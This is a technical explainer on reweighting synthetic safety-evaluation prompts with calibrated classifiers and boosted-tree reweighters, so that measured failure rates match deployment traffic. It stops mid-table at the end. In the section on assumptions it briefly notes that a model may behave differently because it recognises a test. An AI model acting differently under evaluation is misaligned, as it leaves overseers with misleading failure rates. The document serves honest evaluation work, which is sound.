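# Reweighting synthetic evaluation prompts to match deployment traffic with a classifier, and testing whether it worked

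## Why a synthetic test set can give the wrong failure rate, and what weights do

Before a company releases a language model, it usually runs the model on a large set of test prompts to measure its failure rate. This is the share of prompts on which the model does something it should not, such as giving dangerous medical advice or claiming to have run code that it never ran. Many of these prompts are synthetic, meaning that researchers, another language model or a simulated user wrote them. Deployment traffic, the prompts that real users send to the finished product, has a different mix of prompts. The failure rate on the synthetic set is therefore an average over the wrong mix, and it can be off by a factor of two or more even if the graders score every response correctly.

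Reweighting is one way to correct the failure rate. It changes only how much each prompt counts in the average, leaving the prompts and the model's answers unchanged. It gives more weight to the kinds of prompts users send often and less to the kinds they rarely send. Particle physicists do this routinely with simulated collisions, and pollsters do it with survey respondents.

### Where synthetic prompts come from

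*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical generator, an open-source tool from Anthropic. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions. A language model works out what that behaviour would look like, then invents scenarios to elicit it. A model then plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the model under test, until it elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main metric is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

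That procedure doesn't account for how often real users get into such scenarios. The mix depends partly on which model writes the prompts. When Gupta and colleagues had several models write political prompts, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral ones, and Grok 4 wrote more that leaned Democratic than any other model did. Anthropic attaches a warning to frequency estimates from its own audits for much the same reason, since those audits searched for interesting failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes test suites across the industry as blends of synthetic prompts, hand-written prompts and real prompts that evaluators picked for being difficult or adversarial. Such suites are sensible for stress-testing a model, but their failure rates can mislead when read as forecasts of the failure rate in deployment.

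Generators that aren't meant to produce adversarial prompts can also get the mix of topics wrong. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) studied a chatbot that answers students' questions from the web pages of a Warsaw university faculty. They used a Google tool to generate 1,851 questions from those pages, and collected 322 real ones by asking students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the real ones 6.8 (for example, "Session end date?"). Class schedules made up 27.0% of the real questions but 8.3% of the generated ones, while internships made up 2.2% of the real questions and 9.7% of the generated ones. The search component found the right page among its top five results for 90% of generated questions in its best configuration, and for 53% of the real questions that had such a page. Generating more questions would not have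 corrected this, because random subsets of 165 generated questions already had nearly the same topic mix as all 1,851. A larger set mostly makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate for real questions.

Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real people from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Because the topics matched, any remaining gap lay in how users phrase requests, react to answers and supply background. On coding tasks, the divergence between real users and the closest simulator was 0.246, compared with 0.028 between two groups of real users (zero would mean identical behaviour).

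Coding makes up a much smaller share of what users send than AI benchmarks might suggest. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues) found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together account for nearly 80% of conversations. In newer OpenAI figures, practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests and coding help 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on 3.4 million conversations from an opt-in American panel, found that health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten.

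These proportions also change over time, as the fall in writing requests shows. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) split WildChat by month, user group and region, and found significant shifts across all three. Weights therefore apply to a particular user base at a particular time.

### The target quantity and the weighted average

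An evaluator wants the average failure rate over deployment prompts, which can be far from the plain average over the synthetic set. In a made-up example, the synthetic set has 800 coding prompts, on which the model fails 1% of the time, and 200 health prompts, on which it fails 5% of the time. Deployment traffic is 30% coding and 70% health. Each prompt's weight is its topic's share of deployment traffic divided by that topic's share of the synthetic set.

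| | Coding | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Share of synthetic set | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of deployment traffic | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Weight per prompt | 0.375 | 3.5 | |
| Weighted prompts | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Weighted failures | 3 | 35 | 38 |

The plain average is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. The weighted average is 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%, which equals the failure rate deployment would produce (30% of 1% plus 70% of 5%). Calculating the weighted average doesn't require running the model on any new prompts.

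The same step works for any number of prompt types. Write $f(x)$ for the probability that the model fails on prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{syn}}(x)$ for how common that prompt is in deployment traffic and in the synthetic set. The target is

$$R = \sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\, f(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{syn}}(x)\, \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{syn}}(x)}\, f(x).$$

The right-hand side multiplies and divides by the same quantity, so nothing has changed except the point of view: the average now runs over synthetic prompts, each multiplied by the fraction in the middle. That fraction is the density ratio, and a prompt's weight is an estimate of it. With $y_i = 1$ for a failure on synthetic prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

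$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Weighting costs precision. In the example, ten health prompts supply 35 of the 38 weighted failures. One more failure among the health prompts would raise the estimate by 0.35 percentage points, and one more among the coding prompts by about 0.04. The usual summary of this cost is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives the rough number of equally weighted prompts that the set is worth:

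$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.375^2 + 200 \times 3.5^2} \approx 390.$$

With these weights, the 1,000 prompts give about as much precision as 390 equally weighted ones. This figure is a rough guide, because the formula uses only the weights and ignores where the failures fall. A direct calculation puts the standard error of the weighted estimate at about 1.1 percentage points, against 0.4 for the plain average and 1.0 for 390 equally weighted prompts. The loss of precision grows with the mismatch between the test set and deployment traffic. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 332.8, about 75% of the nominal size, in an experiment on income data with groups of different ages, where the largest weight was 4.7. In the two-topic case, the loss is worth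 accepting for most evaluators, because the plain average of 1.8% is wrong despite its small error bar.

### Simulated collisions, polls and patients

If prompts differ only in which of two topics they cover, you can compute each topic's weight by counting prompts and dividing the topic's share of deployment traffic by its share of the test set. Real prompts differ in length, language, tone, subject and much else, and hardly any prompt occurs twice, so counting doesn't give usable shares to divide.

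Physicists have the same difficulty. *Reweighting with Boosted Decision Trees* (Rogozhnikov, 2016) describes how they train software on simulated collisions to pick out a rare particle decay from everything else in the detector. The simulation is imperfect, so the simulated collisions differ from recorded ones in momentum, flight time and other measured variables. Physicists therefore give each simulated collision a weight so that the weighted simulation matches the recorded data. They find the weights using a similar, better-known process for which they have both simulated and recorded examples. Synthetic prompts correspond to simulated collisions, deployment prompts to recorded ones, and measured features of a prompt, such as its length or topic, to the physical variables.

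The older method in physics is the same as the one in the table above: physicists cut the variables into bins and divide one total by the other in each bin. Rogozhnikov notes that this works for one or two variables at most, because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. The alternative is a probabilistic classifier, a program that takes an example's features and returns the probability that the example belongs to one class rather than another. Here the classes are "deployment" and "synthetic", and the probability can be converted into a weight.

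Two measures of mismatch recur in this work. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a random deployment prompt as more deployment-like than a random synthetic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the classifier always ranks the deployment prompt higher. Kucia and Gawlik's figures imply that word count alone would give an AUC of about 0.96 on their two sets of questions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of one variable in two samples. If 90% of deployment prompts but only 20% of synthetic prompts have ten words or fewer, the distance for prompt length is at least 0.7.

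Weighting is most familiar from polling, where each young respondent counts double if young people make up 10% of respondents but 20% of the electorate. Epidemiologists weight patients in observational studies to correct for differences between those who received a treatment and those who did not. In *MANDOLINE*, Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022) drew on both fields to evaluate machine-learning systems. They found that weights based on well-chosen yes-or-no properties of the data could cut estimation error to as little as a third of the error under standard weighting.

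There is less precedent for language models. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, reweighted prompts from existing coding benchmarks to predict four models' scores on other benchmarks, with an average absolute error of 1.1% for code correctness. They modelled the two prompt distributions separately with neural networks instead of training a classifier to distinguish them, and their target was another benchmark, not user traffic. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive a deployment-weighted score for benchmarks, but their experiments test a different estimator from the same paper. No published study appears to have applied the full physics procedure, classifier-based weights followed by the checks that physicists run on them, to synthetic language-model prompts, so whether it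 works for them is an open question.

### Two assumptions

The weighted average equals the deployment failure rate only if the model fails equally often on synthetic and user prompts that are alike in every feature the weights take into account. In the two-topic example, the model must fail on 5% of users' health prompts, as it does on the synthetic ones. If users write vaguer health questions and the model fails on 8% of them, the true rate is 5.9%, but the weighted estimate stays at 3.8%. When the condition holds, statisticians call the difference between the two sources covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outputs for a given input stays fixed.

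Matching prompts on topic alone probably does not make them comparable. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 real requests to coding assistants with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks. It found that 88% of the real requests were sparse, along the lines of "Server crashes on empty input, fix it," compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. In the Warsaw study, the drop in performance on real questions persisted after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for topic, and it appeared in six of the seven largest topics that both sets shared. Weighting by topic would have corrected the topic mix in that study but left most of the error. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, whatever the topic.

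The weighted average also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of deployment prompt must occur in the synthetic set. Weights can increase the influence of prompts in the set, but they can't make up for missing ones. Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5% of what the Warsaw students asked, and the generated set contained none. Chen and colleagues point out that the reverse case is less serious. Synthetic prompts of a kind that users never send get a weight of zero, which lowers the effective sample size but does not bias the result.

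Meeting one of the two requirements makes the other harder to meet. Adding features, such as prompt length or the amount of detail, makes it more plausible that matched prompts are comparable, but it also divides the prompts into finer kinds, some of which will be missing from the synthetic set.

### Reweighting, rewriting and replay

Much recent work on realistic evaluation changes the prompts themselves. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) reports that rewriting test prompts raised the share a classifier judged deployment-like from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random rewriting left it at 15.1%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A judge that had to pick the real conversation out of a pair then chose the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%.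 In *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a prompt generator raised the same measure from 23% to 47% for the user's first message but did not improve it for full transcripts.

Making synthetic prompts more realistic helps satisfy the assumption that comparable prompts fail equally often, but it doesn't correct the proportions. A test set of 800 coding prompts and 200 health prompts would still have an average failure rate of 1.8% even if every prompt were perfectly realistic. Reweighting corrects the proportions but leaves the prompts themselves unchanged, so an evaluator could reasonably do both.

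An evaluator with access to real conversations can also replay them through the new model, as Williams and colleagues do, and skip the synthetic set. Reweighting also needs a sample of deployment traffic, but only to measure its features, so nobody has to score the model's answers to those prompts. This matters most when scoring takes a lot of work. Shi and colleagues give the example of BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark whose makers had to write more than 5,000 tests by hand. When an automated grader can score any response well with little effort, there is much less reason to choose reweighting over replay.

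## The density ratio and how a classifier estimates it

The weight of each prompt estimates its density ratio, $r(x)$:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{syn}}(x)}.$$

A ratio of 3 means the prompt is three times as common in deployment traffic as in the synthetic set. If the synthetic set covers everything users send, the true ratios average exactly 1 over that set.

An evaluator can estimate the density ratio directly, or estimate the two frequencies separately and divide one by the other, as Shi and colleagues did for coding benchmarks. Awaya, Xu and Ma (2025), in *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios*, argue that direct estimation is usually much easier, because two samples worth comparing tend to be similar, which makes their ratio simpler than either distribution. Users' prompts and synthetic ones share most features of ordinary English, and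 these cancel in the division. Physicists rely on the same cancellation. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026), in *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, warn that two separately trained density models can each pass many checks while their ratio stays biased, because their errors are unrelated.

### From the classifier's odds to a weight

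Suppose an evaluator pools $n_{\text{syn}}$ synthetic prompts with $n_{\text{dep}}$ deployment prompts and labels each with its source. Write $c(x)$ for the probability that a prompt with features $x$, drawn at random from this pool, came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

$$c(x) = \frac{n_{\text{dep}}\, p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{n_{\text{dep}}\, p_{\text{dep}}(x) + n_{\text{syn}}\, p_{\text{syn}}(x)}.$$

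The numerator is the number of deployment prompts of this kind that the pool should contain, and the denominator is the number from both sources. The probability that the prompt is synthetic, $1 - c(x)$, has the same denominator, so the denominator drops out when we divide one probability by the other:

$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{n_{\text{dep}}}{n_{\text{syn}}}\, r(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x) = \frac{n_{\text{syn}}}{n_{\text{dep}}} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

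The fraction $c/(1-c)$ is the odds that the prompt came from deployment. A classifier estimates $c(x)$, and the formula turns this estimate into a weight.

If a pool contains 10,000 synthetic and 2,000 deployment prompts, and the classifier gives a synthetic prompt a deployment probability of 0.25, the odds are 0.25/0.75, or one third. Multiplying by the ratio of sample sizes, 10,000/2,000 = 5, gives a weight of about 1.67, so the prompt is two thirds more common in deployment than in the synthetic set. Without the factor of 5, it would look only a third as common. A prediction of 0.25 is high here because deployment prompts make up only a sixth of the pool, and a prediction of exactly one sixth gives a weight of 1.

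The formula also gives the same weights as counting by topic in the two-topic example. The pool combines the synthetic set of 800 coding and 200 health prompts with 1,000 deployment prompts, 300 on coding and 700 on health. Of the 900 health prompts in the pool, 700 come from deployment and 200 are synthetic, so the odds that a health prompt comes from deployment are 700/200, or 3.5. For coding, the odds are 300/800, or 0.375.

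The size correction multiplies every weight by the same number, so it cancels when the weighted average divides by the sum of the weights. It still matters for interpreting individual weights or capping the largest ones, and it affects how some classifiers train.

### What training aims at, and why ranking is not enough

The usual training loss for a probabilistic classifier is cross-entropy. The loss is $-\log c$ for a deployment prompt and $-\log(1-c)$ for a synthetic one, so confident mistakes cost the most. Take all the pooled prompts with features $x$, and let $\eta$ be the share of them that came from deployment. If the classifier outputs the same $c$ for all of them, their average loss is

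$$L(c) = -\eta \log c - (1-\eta)\log(1-c).$$

The derivative of the average loss, $-\eta/c + (1-\eta)/(1-c)$, is zero only at $c = \eta$. If 25 of 100 similar prompts came from deployment, an output of 0.25 gives an average loss of 0.562, compared with 0.655 for an output of 0.1 and 0.693 for 0.5. The output that minimizes the average loss is therefore the true deployment share, which is the quantity in Bayes' rule.

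*Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers* (Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman, 2023) shows that squared error has the same optimum, and that the optimum of some other losses is the ratio itself. Training on finite data only approaches the optimum, though. Rizvi and colleagues trained neural networks on a million samples from two overlapping bell curves with a known ratio. The mean error was 0.008 for both cross-entropy and squared error, and 0.015 and 0.025 for two losses that target the ratio directly. Changing the networks' output function reduced the two larger errors to about 0.008, so the choice of output function mattered as much as the choice of loss.

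Evaluators often judge a classifier by its AUC, which depends only on how it ranks prompts, but the weights depend on the probabilities themselves. The table compares three classifiers on the two-topic pool. One outputs the correct probabilities, one squares the correct odds, and one takes their square root.

| Classifier | Health: probability | Health: weight | Coding: probability | Coding: weight | Estimated failure rate |
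|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 3.5 | 0.27 | 0.375 | 3.8% |
| Overconfident | 0.92 | 12.25 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 4.8% |
| Underconfident | 0.65 | 1.87 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 2.7% |

All three rank health prompts above coding prompts and have an AUC of 0.75, yet only one gives the right failure rate.

The other two lack calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual shares, so that a quarter of the prompts it scores at 0.25 came from deployment. The usual fix is to set aside some labelled prompts, compare the predicted probabilities with the actual shares, and fit an increasing curve that converts the predictions into the shares.

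Calibration can also make the estimated ratio less accurate. In *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015), a well-trained, well-calibrated classifier matched the exact answer within its estimated uncertainty. But when Awaya and colleagues applied that paper's calibration method to boosted trees, they got worse results than without it. In one two-dimensional test, the mean squared error of the log ratio rose from 0.043 to 0.207, and some estimates were infinite. An estimated ratio becomes infinite when the calibration data contain no examples from the denominator's distribution at some score, so too little data is a plausible cause. A smooth curve with two or three parameters is less prone to this problem, which matters when the deployment sample is small.

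A calibrated classifier can still be uninformative. In the pool of 12,000, a classifier that gives every prompt a probability of one sixth is perfectly calibrated, but its weights are all 1, so it corrects nothing. An evaluator needs a classifier that is calibrated and separates the sources as well as the features allow.

### The procedure

With 10,000 synthetic and 2,000 deployment prompts, the estimate takes these steps:

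1. Compute the same features for every prompt in both samples.
2. Split the pool into five folds, each with 2,000 synthetic and 400 deployment prompts. Keep related prompts in the same fold.
3. Leave one fold out. Train the classifier on three of the others (6,000 synthetic and 1,200 deployment prompts), using only the features and the source labels.
4. Fit the calibration curve on the remaining fold.
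5. Score the synthetic prompts in the fold left out, and repeat until every synthetic prompt has a score from a classifier that did not train on it.
6. Convert each calibrated probability into a weight with the odds formula. The size factor comes from the data used for training and calibration. Here it is still 5, but it would be 1 if the evaluator had discarded synthetic prompts to make the two samples equal.
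7. Divide the weights by their mean, so that they average 1.
8. Average the outcomes with these weights.

The folds guard against memorisation. A flexible classifier can learn to recognise individual training prompts and give all the synthetic ones probabilities close to zero, so that the differences between their weights are mostly noise. For the same reason, Rogozhnikov advises physicists to judge a reweighting rule only on data not used to train it.

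Related prompts need to stay together because holding a prompt out defeats its purpose if the training data contains a near-copy. Generators often write many versions of one scenario, and one user may send many similar messages. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) handles this for a different task, predicting which prompts will make a model fail. It groups prompts by intent and assigns each group to one of five folds, so no classifier scores a prompt after training on another from the same group.

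The weights hold only for the users behind the deployment sample, so it matters what that sample excludes. Williams and colleagues, for instance, used traffic from ChatGPT users who let their data be used to improve models, and excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts and the developer interface.

### Where the estimate is least accurate

Classifiers are least accurate at estimating the large weights, which matter most. Rogozhnikov found that classifier-based weights are inaccurate where the density ratio is high. Rogozhnikov's explanation is that nearly all the examples in these regions come from one source, so the source is easy to predict and the examples add little to the training loss.

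An error in a large weight raises the classifier's training loss much less than an error by the same factor in a moderate weight, so training does less to correct it. Suppose 98% of the pooled prompts of some kind come from deployment, but the classifier outputs 0.95. In the pool of 12,000 prompts, the correct weight is 245 and the estimated weight is 95, yet this error raises the average loss on those prompts by only 0.012. Where the two sources are evenly mixed, getting the weight wrong by the same factor raises the loss by 0.108, about nine times as much.

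Zellinger (2024) shows in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* that this follows from the choice of loss. Each loss determines how much an error counts at each value of the ratio $r$. For the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with the standard output function, the factor is $1/(r(1+r))$, so an error of a given size counts about 55 times less at a ratio of 10 than at a ratio of 1. Zellinger derived losses in which errors at large ratios count more, and tested one on 484 tasks that used weights to choose settings for neural networks. It was among the best methods in 56% of the comparisons, against 13% for the logistic loss. But its average gain in accuracy over the logistic loss was at most 1.5 percentage points, and choosing between settings tolerates more error in the weights than estimating a failure rate does.

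Unequal sample sizes cause a separate problem. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, warn that ratios from binary classifiers can be severely biased when the sample sizes differ or when the two distributions overlap poorly in places. They credit the finding to Awaya and colleagues, who traced the effect of sample size to the way boosting works. Boosting adds up many small decision trees, usually in small steps, and stops early to avoid overfitting, so its estimates stay near their starting point, which is often a probability of one half. With 10,000 synthetic and 2,000 deployment prompts, that probability corresponds to a ratio of 5, so early stopping pulls the weights towards 5 instead of 1, the ratio that means "no difference".

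Awaya and colleagues measured the effect of unequal sample sizes in 50 simulated datasets per setting, with known true ratios. In one 20-dimensional test, the error of a boosted classifier rose from 0.061 with 5,000 examples on each side to 0.139 with 9,000 on one side and 1,000 on the other. When the same kind of trees were trained on a loss that averages over each sample separately, the error rose from 0.049 to 0.090. These figures probably overstate the harm to a weighted failure rate, because dividing by the mean weight removes any error common to all prompts and leaves only the error that varies between them.

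The evaluator can easily correct for the unequal sample sizes by counting each deployment prompt five times in training, so that both samples have equal total weight. A probability of one half then corresponds to a ratio of 1, and the odds need no further correction. This does not make up for a small deployment sample, though. In simulations by Awaya and colleagues, the uncertainty estimates were about as reliable with 500 examples on each side as with 500 on one side and 4,500 on the other. Generating more synthetic prompts may therefore do little to improve the weights if the deployment sample stays small.

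Xu and colleagues avoid very large ratios by estimating a different quantity, the relative density ratio, which compares deployment with an even mixture of both sources:

$$r_{\text{rel}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{\text{dep}}(x) + p_{\text{syn}}(x)\right)} = \frac{2\,r(x)}{r(x)+1}.$$

It always lies between 0 and 2, and equals 1 where the sources match. In simulations with 1,000 examples from each source, a neural network trained to estimate it had a mean squared error of 0.06 in two dimensions and 0.19 in 100. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, had errors of 0.20 and 0.30. The neural network's greater flexibility, rather than the different target, may explain part of that difference.

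For an evaluator, the relative ratio is better suited to diagnosis than to weighting. Values near 2 indicate kinds of prompts that the synthetic set lacks, and values near 0 indicate kinds that users hardly send. Used as a weight, it would give 2.7% instead of 3.8% in the two-topic example, because the weighted prompts would no longer match deployment traffic. Converting it back into an ordinary ratio restores the instability, since small differences become large ones. Relative ratios of 1.979 and 1.992, for example, correspond to ordinary ratios of 95 and 245. Distributions that are far apart need other remedies, which are discussed under overlap.

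### Propensity scores and realism scores

Epidemiologists use the term propensity score for the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a treatment. The classifier's output $c(x)$ is the same kind of quantity, with "came from deployment" in place of "received the treatment". This score depends on how many prompts the evaluator collected from each source. With 10,000 deployment prompts instead of 2,000, the prompt that scored 0.25 would score 0.625, while its density ratio would still be 1.67. To estimate the failure rate in deployment, the evaluator weights synthetic prompts by the odds $c/(1-c)$. Weighting them by $1/(1-c)$, as in standard inverse-propensity weighting, would instead estimate the failure rate for the whole pool, with both sources mixed.

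A realism score is a judge model's rating of how much a prompt or transcript looks like real use. It measures plausibility, which is a poor guide to how often similar prompts occur in deployment. A natural coding question should still get a weight of 0.375 if the synthetic set has too many coding questions, and a stilted health question may be the only one in the set that represents thousands of real ones. Williams and colleagues test forecasts of misbehaviour rates separately from realism and from the model's awareness of being evaluated.

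### Generated images, agents and audio recordings

Averages over samples from a generative model are biased, much as averages over synthetic prompts are. To correct this bias, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, trained a calibrated neural network to tell generated samples from real ones. They weighted each generated sample by the network's odds that it was real, multiplied by the ratio of the dataset sizes. Dividing the weights by their sum worked best.

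For small generated photographs, weighting moved scores on standard quality measures closer to those of real images, but most of the gap remained. For one image generator, the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) fell from 20.4 to 17.3, compared with 5.2 for real images. Grover and colleagues also tested weighting on simulated control tasks, the closest parallel to forecasting a failure rate. They used a learned simulation to predict how well a control policy would perform, and weighting cut the error of those predictions by about half.

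They also noted that generated images often contain small artefacts that let the classifier identify them with high confidence, which shrinks some weights to almost nothing. The same difficulty applies to synthetic prompts. One of their remedies, flattening, raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. This reduces the variance but undoes part of the correction. In the two-topic example, a power of one half turns the correct weights into the underconfident ones in the table, and the estimate drops to 2.7%.

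*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to decide when to stop a language-model agent's run. It estimates how much more likely a sequence of quality scores is in a failing run than in a successful one, by fitting logistic regression to a few hundred runs and correcting its odds for the share of successes. The threshold for stopping a run comes from separate data, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the ratio is inaccurate. A weighted failure rate has no such safeguard, so errors in the weights directly affect the result.

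*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the evaluation problem. It estimates a system's accuracy on a large pool of recordings when people can label only a few. The researchers treated 1,620 ten-second clips from 15 kinds of places as the deployment set, then drew labelled subsets of 50 to 1,550 clips with five selection methods, repeating each setting 500 times. Because all the clips had labels, they could compare every weighted estimate with the true accuracy on the full set.

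Their classifier was logistic regression on 100 numbers that the audio system computes for each clip. They used its odds as weights, without a separate calibration step, and scaled them to average 1. The results depended heavily on how the subset had come about:

- When the selection method picked clips as different from one another as possible, the plain accuracy was too low. Logistic regression brought it close to the truth for subsets of up to 300 clips, and did better than two methods based on local density.
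- When the method picked one typical clip from each cluster, logistic regression overshot substantially, and the two density-based methods tracked the truth closely.
- When the method picked the clips about which the system was least certain, no weighting method corrected the error.

The last failure probably came from a lack of overlap, since a small subset of the least certain clips contains none that the system classifies with confidence. Synthetic prompts written to provoke failures may have the same problem. They also have different authors from deployment prompts, a difficulty the audio study did not face because all its clips came from the same recordings.

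## The boosted-tree reweighter from particle physics

### Weighting by bins

The simplest way to estimate density ratios is to count prompts in bins. An evaluator might sort prompts by length into bins of 1 to 5 words, 6 to 10 words and so on, then multiply the weight of every synthetic prompt in a bin by

$$m_{\text{bin}} = \frac{w_{\text{bin, dep}}}{w_{\text{bin, syn}}},$$

where the two $w$ terms are the total weights of the deployment and synthetic prompts in that bin. If the samples are equally large and every prompt starts with a weight of 1, these totals are just counts.

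This works for one or two features. With ten bins per feature, two features need 100 bins, three need 1,000 and five need 100,000. A sample of 2,000 deployment prompts would average 20 per bin with two features but only 2 with three. A bin with one deployment prompt and four synthetic ones gives a multiplier of 0.25, but chance could easily have made it 0 or 0.5. Wider bins hold more prompts but make the correction cruder, and smoothing counts across neighbouring bins helps a little. The documentation of mcreweight, a reweighting package from the LHCb experiment at CERN, still recommends bins mainly for one or two variables and treats about four as the limit (mcreweight's *Reweighting methods*).

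Correcting a few features can also make others worse. In a test with 11 variables, Rogozhnikov used bins to correct two that differed strongly between simulation and real data. Seven of the other nine matched the real data less well than before.

One workaround is to correct a single feature at a time and cycle through all of them repeatedly, which pollsters call raking. *Search for pair production of higgsinos in final states* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019) cycled through its variables three times as a cross-check on boosted trees, and the two methods agreed well. But raking matches each feature separately, so it can get the shares of long prompts and health prompts right and still leave too few long health prompts.

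### One round of the algorithm

Rogozhnikov's boosted-tree reweighter also multiplies weights bin by bin, but it uses a decision tree to choose the bins from the data, with only a few large bins at a time. The tree sorts prompts by yes-or-no questions about one feature at a time, such as "more than ten words?", until each prompt reaches a final group, called a leaf. Each leaf is a bin. A shallow tree has only a few questions in a row, so its leaves stay large.

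The algorithm looks for the tree with the highest symmetrised chi-squared:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\text{leaf}} \frac{(w_{\text{leaf, syn}} - w_{\text{leaf, dep}})^2}{w_{\text{leaf, syn}} + w_{\text{leaf, dep}}}.$$

Comparing every possible tree would take too long, so the algorithm builds one greedily. It tries the available features and thresholds, keeps the split with the highest score, and repeats the search in both resulting groups.

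Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 synthetic and 1,000 deployment prompts, each with a weight of 1, and the tree splits only on whether a prompt has more than ten words.

| | Leaf A: more than ten words | Leaf B: ten words or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts | 300 | 700 |
| Deployment prompts | 100 | 900 |
| Contribution to chi-squared | 200² / 400 = 100 | 200² / 1,600 = 25 |
| Multiplier | 100 / 300 = 0.33 | 900 / 700 = 1.29 |
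| Weighted synthetic prompts afterwards | 100 | 900 |

The split scores 125. A question that divided the synthetic prompts 550 to 450 and the deployment prompts 450 to 550 would score only 20, so the algorithm would use the question about length.

The criterion favours large leaves. Each leaf's contribution is roughly the square of its gap in standard deviations, so the gaps in leaves A and B are about ten and five standard deviations. A leaf with three synthetic prompts and one deployment prompt has the same ratio as leaf A but contributes only 1.

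The algorithm stores each leaf's multiplier as a logarithm and applies it to the synthetic prompts in that leaf:

$$\lambda_{\text{leaf}} = \log \frac{w_{\text{leaf, dep}}}{w_{\text{leaf, syn}}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w \times e^{\lambda_{\text{leaf}}}.$$

Deployment prompts keep their weights. Rogozhnikov's paper inverts the fraction inside the logarithm, putting simulation over real data, which contradicts its own formula for bins. Using that fraction would triple the weights in leaf A, which already has too many synthetic prompts. The correct fraction is deployment over synthetic. *Boosted decision tree reweighting of simulated neutrino interactions* (Lin, Akhter and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives the equivalent formula, with target over source.

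### Repeating the round

After one round, the synthetic set has the right share of long prompts, but it may still differ from deployment traffic in topic, tone or the finer details of length. The algorithm fits a second tree to the reweighted prompts, multiplies the weights again, and continues for dozens of trees. If every prompt starts with a weight of 1, its final weight is

$$w(x) = \exp\Big(\eta \sum_{t} \lambda_t(x)\Big),$$

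where $\lambda_t(x)$ is the log ratio of the leaf that the prompt reaches in tree $t$. The learning rate $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks every correction. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first multiplier for leaf A is 0.80 instead of 0.33. If the same question won every time, each round would remove a fifth of the remaining gap on the logarithmic scale, and ten rounds would remove about 89% of it. Usually other questions win in between. That is useful when features are related, because correcting the topic mix also changes the mix of lengths.

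An ordinary boosted classifier also adds up many small trees, but it chooses splits to reduce its classification loss. The reweighter chooses splits to find regions where the weights need to change. Rogozhnikov designed it this way because ordinary classifiers gave inaccurate weights where the density ratio was high.

mcreweight also offers a method between the two. It trains an ordinary classifier, turns the odds into a small weight update, and trains another classifier on the reweighted data. Its documentation explains that a single classifier often captures only the main difference between the samples.

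### The test on 11 variables

Rogozhnikov compared three methods of reweighting simulated particle decays to match real ones. Binning used two variables, and the ordinary classifier and the boosted-tree reweighter used all 11. The table shows the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the simulated and real data for six of the 11 variables, where zero would be a perfect match.

| Variable | Before | Bins | Ordinary classifier | Boosted-tree reweighter |
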